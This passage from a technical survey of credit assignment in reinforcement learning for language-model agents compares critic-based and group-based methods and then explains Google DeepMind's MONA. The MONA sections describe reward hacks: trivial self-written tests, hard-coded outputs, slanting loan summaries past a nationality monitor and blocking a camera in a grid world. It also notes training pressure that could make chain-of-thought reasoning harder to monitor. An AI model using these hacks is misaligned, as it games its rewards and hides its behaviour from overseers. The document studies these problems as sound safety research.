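$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\;\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}^{\text{local}}_{s,i},$$

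where $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments. They acknowledge that this only approximates GAE over the whole run. True GAE counts a step's own change in value in full wherever the step occurs, while the correction shrinks that change along with everything else in the segment. In a run of four equal segments, with $\lambda$ set by the total length, credit in the first segment falls to about 61% of its usual size.

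CompactionRL raised a 106-billion-parameter GLM model to 66.4% on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 6.6 points above the same model using compaction without this training. A 30-billion-parameter model gained 5.5 points, reaching 56.0%. All the trained versions used PPO, so this comparison does not test whether a critic works better than a group average.

### Single-rollout asynchronous optimization

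That test comes from Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SAO, was also part of GLM-5.2's training. It samples one run per task and trains on it as soon as it finishes. With no group to supply a baseline, everything depends on the critic, and SAO changes the way it learns:

- The critic gets two updates for every update of the policy, so that it can keep up with the policy's changes.
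- Its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stay frozen during reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues had found that the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's and that the excess came mainly from these layers.
- The critic trains on a large set of runs before reinforcement learning starts.
- GAE skips the text that tools return.

The last change connects the final token of one response directly to the first token of the next. The credit for that final token includes

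$$\delta = V(\text{start of next response}) - V(\text{end of this response}),$$

with no predictions in between. A tool may return thousands of tokens that the model did not write, and skipping them keeps the final reward from fading as it passes back through them. Hou and colleagues also say that skipping filters out the randomness of the tool's output, but this is only partly true. Suppose a search returns a useful page half the time, however the model words the query, and the value then moves from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. The end of the query gets +0.3 or −0.3 for a matter of luck. These amounts average to zero, like the lottery winnings in Pan and Schölkopf's example, but they still add noise.

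SAO also replaces PPO's clipping. In asynchronous training, the model may be updated several times while it is generating one run, so there is no single old policy to compare the new one with. SAO stores each token's probability when it is generated and divides the token's current probability by the stored one. If the ratio falls outside a fixed range, SAO drops the token from the update. The range was 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics experiments and 0.2 to 4 in the coding experiments.

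Suppose a token appears in a successful run, and other updates have since lowered its probability from 0.5 to 0.3. PPO's one-sided clipping would still push the probability up. With the range used for mathematics, SAO ignores the token because the run has become too unreliable to learn from at that point. But SAO allows much larger increases than PPO does, since a token's probability can rise nearly sixfold before it no longer receives credit.

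### Clipping or critic

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For mathematics, the model could run Python programs, and they first trained it on worked examples of doing so. For software tasks, they started reinforcement learning directly from the released model.

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
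| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% | 75.2% | 53.3% | 23.0% |
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | 76.0% | 55.8% | not reported |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 74.0% | 29.8% |

Most of the gain over GRPO came from the clipping. It accounts for 9.3 of the 13.1 points between GRPO and SAO on AIME 2025, and for 65% to 80% of the difference on the other three mathematics benchmarks. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and its scores in the table are the last ones before the collapse. Training stayed stable for far longer with the new clipping, so the improvement comes from hundreds of additional updates as well as from better updates.

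How much of the gain is credited to each change depends on the order in which the changes are added. Without the new clipping, a run with VAPO's critic scored 91.3% on AIME 2025, 7.1 points above GRPO, before it also collapsed. The critic seems to have helped in both comparisons, but it did not make training stable.

The gap between the last two rows also has other possible causes. Each update used 128 runs, which covered 128 different tasks in SAO but only 16 in GRPO, which ran each task eight times. Some of GRPO's 16 groups will have provided no training signal because all eight runs got the same score. A version of SAO with only the new clipping scored 94.2% on AIME 2025, so moving to single runs may add little until the critic is well trained. On SWE-bench Verified, the 2.8-point difference is 14 of 500 tasks.

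A further experiment shows that single runs need a good baseline. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same task, the model scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below its starting score. Because each task is run only once per pass through the data, those eight rewards come from eight passes, during which the model may have improved a lot.

The ablations of the critic itself are less consistent. Training the attention layers as well lowered the score on AIME 2025 from 97.3% to 90.6%, but on BeyondAIME only from 74.8% to 74.5%. Updating the critic once per batch lowered BeyondAIME by 5 points and AIME by only 2.3. AIME has so few problems that chance may explain part of the inconsistency.

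Hou and colleagues got better results on AIME 2025 by assigning credit to each token than to each turn, even though a turn may seem the natural unit. When they treated each turn as one action, with a single advantage for all its tokens, the better of two versions scored 87.3% after 400 updates, compared with 89.8% for token-level credit. One turn can contain a long stretch of reasoning, so a single advantage still gives many reasoning steps the same credit.

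### A reproduction without the pretrained critic

Z.ai has not released SAO's pretrained critic, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese retailer JD.com reproduced SAO without pretraining the critic and compared it with GRPO in *Li2SAO*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 updates on two versions of the same mathematics problems. In one version the model wrote a single solution, and in the other it could call Python over several turns. The table gives the average accuracy of one attempt on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, and also includes their own method, Li2SAO.

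| Training | Single solution | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 63.6% | 61.8% |
| SAO without critic pretraining | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| Li2SAO | 67.0% | 64.6% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that GRPO suits single-turn reasoning and the critic suits tool use. But both differences are under two points, measured on 90 problems with apparently one training run each, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

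The early part of training gives clearer evidence. After 100 updates, the critic-based version was 9.9 points behind GRPO on single solutions and 6.0 points behind with tools. Its critic started as a copy of the policy and had trained for only ten steps when the policy's updates began. At that point, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on single solutions and −5 with tools. A value of −3 means the errors had four times the variance of the returns, so always predicting the average return would have worked much better. The explained variance rose above zero between steps 30 and 36, but the policy's earlier updates had already used some very noisy advantages.

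Li2SAO starts with groups of runs and switches to single runs once the critic is ready. In the first phase, the policy trains on GRPO's advantages from groups of eight, while the critic learns to predict each run's reward minus the group average. An ordinary critic can achieve a low error just by recognising which problems are hard, as VinePPO's accuracy tests showed. Subtracting the average removes the problem's difficulty from the target, so the critic has to learn what separates right answers to a problem from wrong ones. In the three-step example, its ideal prediction after the choice of A would be +0.22, close to the true gain of +0.25.

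The switch happens after 60 to 150 updates, when the critic explains part of the variation within groups and usually ranks right answers above wrong ones. Li2SAO led both other methods from the first measurement at 100 updates and finished ahead of GRPO by 3.4 points on single solutions and 2.8 with tools. A group average and a critic can complement each other because the average works from the start, while the critic needs training first.

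### Critics that follow the value

Checking whether a critic's predictions move in the right direction is a stricter test than measuring its average error. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 continuations at each of nine points in a model's answers to estimate how the value changed between them. An ordinary PPO critic predicted the direction of the change correctly 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the chance of success by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

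An ordinary critic predicts the value at each token separately, so small errors at neighbouring tokens can hide the real change between them. TPPO (Tracking-Value PPO) has the critic output a change at each token and adds these changes up:

$$V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i\le t} f_\psi(s_i)\Big).$$

The sum is the log-odds of success, which OPPO also tracks, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. The critic learns only from final outcomes, using binary cross-entropy loss, and needs no additional samples.

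Wang and colleagues trained two base models on mathematics problems with groups of eight. The averages below cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| VAPO | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 45.9% |

These are single-turn problems, where Bai and colleagues found that GRPO did better than a critic. The two results are compatible if the critic's quality matters more than the type of task. An ordinary critic roughly matched GRPO here as well, and only the redesigned one did clearly better.

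It is less certain that TPPO's gains come from assigning credit to the right steps. When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and compared critics trained with the same loss, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time and the ordinary one 50.7%. That is a small difference to account for a gain of seven or eight points in accuracy. They also report that TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's, but they measured this with $\lambda$ = 1, where the advantage is $R - V_t$. With any value between 0 and 1, this advantage is positive at every step of a right answer and negative at every step of a wrong one. TPPO's formula keeps the value in that range, while an ordinary critic can predict 1.2, which gives a right answer a negative advantage. Part of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the baseline between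 0 and 1. An ordinary critic with the same bounded output performed better than PPO but worse than TPPO.

### Step credit for agents without a critic

Actions can also be compared when agents return to the same situation. Suppose two runs of a household task reach a closed fridge. One agent opens it and eventually succeeds, while the other walks away and fails. The GiGPO method compares the later rewards of these two actions and adds the result to GRPO's advantage. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* extends this by merging identical observations from all the runs into one graph and crediting each action with the change in estimated value between two points of the graph.

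But agents can reach the same observation through different histories. One agent at the fridge may already hold the object it needs while the other does not, so the difference in their results is weak evidence about the value of opening the door. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* finds that such mismatches can severely bias the advantages. Its method, HGPO, groups steps by how much history they share.

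*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the simple groups but varies how much each step relies on them. Its method, GACA, gives the step-level comparison more weight when the model's response was improbable for that run, because it assumes such steps are more often real choices. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of housework, GACA succeeded on 96.9% of tasks, compared with 85.9% using only whole-run credit, 84.6% using only step credit, and 93.1% using the best fixed mixture. The lead over the fixed mixture is about five of the 128 test tasks. It may be partly luck, because the test was small and the researchers chose the checkpoint that scored best on it. The gain over using either kind of credit alone is much larger.

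These methods work best in small simulated worlds where different runs often reach the same state. Two software agents that have each edited several files will seldom be in exactly the same state, and after compaction even the summaries of similar work will differ in wording. A critic can generalise between states that are similar but not identical.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProVer, which, like VinePPO, compares new completions from intermediate points in a run, but uses only two points. A separate language model examines a successful run alongside failed runs of the same task and proposes a short stretch that may explain the success. The trainer then restores the simulation to its state just before that stretch and just after it, and lets the current policy finish the task several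 times from each. If the success rate is higher after the stretch, the trainer multiplies the difference by a constant and adds it to GRPO's advantage for the tokens in the stretch.

Across housework, shopping and search tasks, ProVer achieved a relative improvement over GRPO of 9.9% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1% with a 4-billion-parameter one. The trainer must be able to rewind the environment, which is possible with a simulated shop but usually not with a live website.

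Setting negative estimates to zero also introduces a bias. Suppose a stretch makes no difference, and the policy succeeds half the time whether it continues from before or after the stretch. With four continuations from each point, the estimated difference averages zero, but the average rises to +0.14 once negative values are set to zero. Irrelevant stretches of successful runs therefore get a bonus on average. More continuations would shrink this bias, and a good choice of stretches would make it matter less.

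### Current practice at Z.ai

Z.ai used the same method for its next model, GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, training again used single-rollout optimization and compacted segments, with a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. SiliconANGLE also reports that the company built its training system on SAO and on slime, its software for asynchronous training. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from later training, including a 50% improvement on the company's own coding benchmark. Those gains show that the method keeps working as training grows, but it is unclear how much of them came from the critic and how much from the additional tasks.

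By the earlier estimate of 14 bytes per parameter, a fully trained critic as large as GLM-5.2 would take about 10.5 terabytes of memory before gradients, although freezing the attention layers removes some of that. Z.ai's decision to use a critic suggests that for very long runs, the time lost waiting for groups can matter more than the extra memory. Lambert wrote in December 2026 that reinforcement learning at the frontier is mostly a matter of engineering, stability and throughput. SAO fits that view because its largest measured gain came from preventing collapse, and the first argument given for single runs concerns delay and stale data.

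## Withholding credit for later outcomes in MONA

The critics in the previous section help carry a final reward back to the early steps of a long task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Google DeepMind that deliberately prevents this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, without counting any reward from later steps.

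MONA is designed to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps, each insufficient on its own. For example, an early step might weaken the evaluation that a later step has to pass. Developers usually correct the reward after they notice a hack, which works only if they can recognise it. MONA is meant to work even when they can't, because the step that prepares the hack gets no credit for the reward the hack earns later.

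### The two objectives

A step in MONA is usually a whole turn, such as one response or one tool call. The two methods credit step $t$ with different totals:

$$\text{Ordinary: } G_t = r_t + \sum_{k>t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } G_t = r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward, the same as $r_t$, and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's approval. To train a language model this way, the trainer cuts each run into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and applies an ordinary policy gradient.

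Without the approval, MONA is ordinary training with the discount factor $\gamma$ set to 0. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 in generalized advantage estimation does not have the same effect, because the critic learns its predictions from later rewards. Scoring each step doesn't stop later outcomes from affecting the credit for earlier steps either if the trainer adds up the scores over the run, as PPO normally does.

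Training from human preferences often already works like MONA. InstructGPT's training, for example, did not credit a response for what happened later in the conversation. The difference between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning matters for agents, whose tasks run over many turns.

### Writing tests and then code

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts a list. In step 1 it writes ten tests, and in step 2 it writes code, whose reward is the share of those tests it passes. Half the time the tests are thorough. The other half they are ten copies of one weak test, with an already sorted list as input. A grader checks whether the tests are correct, and its score adds at most 0.1 to the reward. It scores the copies slightly lower because they look odd. The model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests on average but all of the weak ones, since it can pass those by returning the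 list unchanged.

| | Thorough tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's score for step 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Average reward for step 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary return for step 1 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| Ordinary advantage of step 1 | −0.195 | +0.195 |
| MONA's reward for step 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| MONA's advantage for step 1 | +0.005 | −0.005 |

Ordinary training makes the weak tests more likely because the code later passes them. This credit assignment is correct, since weak tests do lead to more reward, and a more accurate critic would only teach the model to write them sooner. MONA ignores the reward for the code when it trains the test-writing step, so the grader's slight preference determines the direction of the update.

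If the grader scored both kinds of test equally, MONA's advantage would be zero and nothing would push the model towards thorough tests. Daniel Filan raised this objection with David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, in the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025). Lindner replied that the grader in their experiment, a language model, probably gave more comprehensive tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, which might even favour weak tests slightly because simple tests are easier to get right.

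### The coding experiment

Farquhar and colleagues used the same two-step design with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They built a set of 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The model could already solve most problems of this kind, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, and each ran with ten random seeds.

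After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were writing better code, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem asked for a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary model tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also included whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary model was typically repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested its function on a list that was already sorted, and the function returned its input unchanged, whereas the MONA model's function sorted the list. Later, the ordinary model often wrote functions that just returned a constant.

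The ordinary model earned more training reward, but the MONA model did better on high-quality tests that were not used to train either model. Farquhar and colleagues plot these scores without stating the margin.

The set-up made the hack unusually attractive. The code reward included a penalty of 0.002 per character, or between 0.2 and 1 in total for typical answers. Cutting 100 characters therefore raised the reward by 0.2, twice the most that the grader's score could add. Trivial tests let very short code pass, so writing them earned the model both the reward for passing and a smaller length penalty. The experiment is good evidence that MONA removes this incentive when it exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training of coding models would create it. Lindner said that nobody would build a real coding agent this way, and that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations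 but did not achieve them.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

A second experiment tested where the approval may come from. The model summarised a loan application in step 1 and decided on it in step 2 from that summary alone. In the artificial data, every Welsh applicant deserved a loan and no English applicant did, while the applicants' finances pointed to the right decision 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality.

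MONA reached roughly 0.4. Ordinary training exceeded that, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The ordinary model had learned to describe English applicants in a more doubtful tone and to use that tone when deciding. Changing only the nationality in an application greatly lowered the ordinary model's score but did not affect the MONA model's.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the grader's approval with a measured outcome. A frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The hack returned even though training still covered one step at a time, because a slanted summary also influenced the frozen model.

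This result means that many of the step-credit methods described so far can't be used as a source of approval. VinePPO and *Math-Shepherd* value a step by the results of its continuations, so the step's credit includes later reward. They try to predict the final reward as accurately as possible, which helps if the reward is right but is harmful if it can be exploited. In MONA, the overseer should judge whether a step looks useful without seeing what it leads to.

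### The cost of an overseer's blind spots

Suppose training can change only the choice between methods A and B in the three-step problem, and an overseer must approve that choice without seeing the result. Ordinary training would raise the pass rate from 0.5 towards 0.75. If the overseer sees no difference between the methods, MONA gives the choice no credit and the pass rate stays at 0.5. If the overseer mistakenly prefers B, the pass rate falls towards 0.25. The trainer accepts this bias in return for safety.

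Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which baffled experts. They doubt MONA could have learned it. Filan was less sure, since neither Lee nor the commentators dismissed the move once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program using an amateur's judgement as the approval signal. That experiment would measure how far a model can surpass its overseer.

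A model trained with MONA should be able to surpass its overseer to some extent, because judging a step is often easier than thinking of it. The paper proves a version of this for the case where the approval is the value that an expert would achieve after the step. MONA then chooses the action with the highest $Q$ under the expert's policy. This is one round of policy improvement, a standard procedure that never does worse than the policy it starts from. However, the guarantee applies to the measured reward, which may be wrong. In the sorting example, an honest expert's code would also pass every weak test but perhaps not every thorough one, so approval calculated from test results could still favour weak tests.

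The two language model experiments hardly test this drawback. Writing ten sensible tests or summarising a few facts takes little skill, so the first step needed little training. In a more informative experiment, set in a small grid world, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can get more reward by blocking a camera with a box and then pushing in both. With good approval, MONA learned the intended behaviour. With very noisy approval, the agent needed credit from several later steps to do the task well. Crediting more future reward generally improved performance but eventually brought the hack back. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the trainer could safely credit reward from further ahead, but in practice nobody knows how many steps an undiscovered hack will need.

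### The 2026 follow-up

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests approval from a trained model in the same grid world. In the original team's released data, ordinary PPO ended up hacking in 91.5% of runs and behaving as intended in 7.7%, while MONA with perfect approval hacked in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward.

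The best run with trained classifiers showed no hacking, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low score to short training, with 1,536 steps of PPO compared with about a million in the original. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an agent that seldom completes the task has had little chance to learn the hack. The classifiers also needed examples labelled as hacking, which an overseer who can't recognise the hack couldn't provide.

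### Exploits that remain

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding experiment, a model could write good tests and then write code that checked for each test input and returned the expected output. Lindner said that this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary training, and that the length penalty was meant to discourage it. If each special case takes 40 characters, ten of them reduce the reward by 0.8. A chatbot that flatters users within a single response is another example, because the reward for flattery comes at once.

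A longer step gives the model more room for such exploits. With a shorter step, the overseer has less to judge at a time but must do more of the planning. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo.

The approval can also be wrong. A model trained with MONA still has an incentive to make its current step look good, even when it isn't. The most difficult case in Filan's discussion with Lindner arises when an overseer correctly predicts that a plan will score well but doesn't see that it will do so by bad means. An overseer who didn't foresee the high score would not reward the preparation, and one who understood the whole plan would reject it. Lindner thought such partial understanding was unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, but more likely for a prediction market, where traders might foresee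 the high score without anyone explaining it. Filan's example was a model that hands the work to another program or a company, whose methods the overseer can't foresee, and Lindner had no general solution.

A step that prepares a hack may also earn high approval for unrelated reasons, so a model trained with MONA can still learn a hack by accident. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and correct. They present it as preparation for more capable systems.

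### Reasoning before a rewarded answer

MONA withholds credit only between steps, and a model's reasoning usually belongs to the same step as its answer. When both receive the same advantage, as in GRPO, a reward computed only on the answer also makes the reasoning before it more or less likely. Training therefore favours whatever reasoning leads to rewarded answers, even if it is too unclear or incomplete for people to check for misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that such indirect pressure could make reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found no material loss of monitorability in two large training runs but does not rule one out at larger scales.
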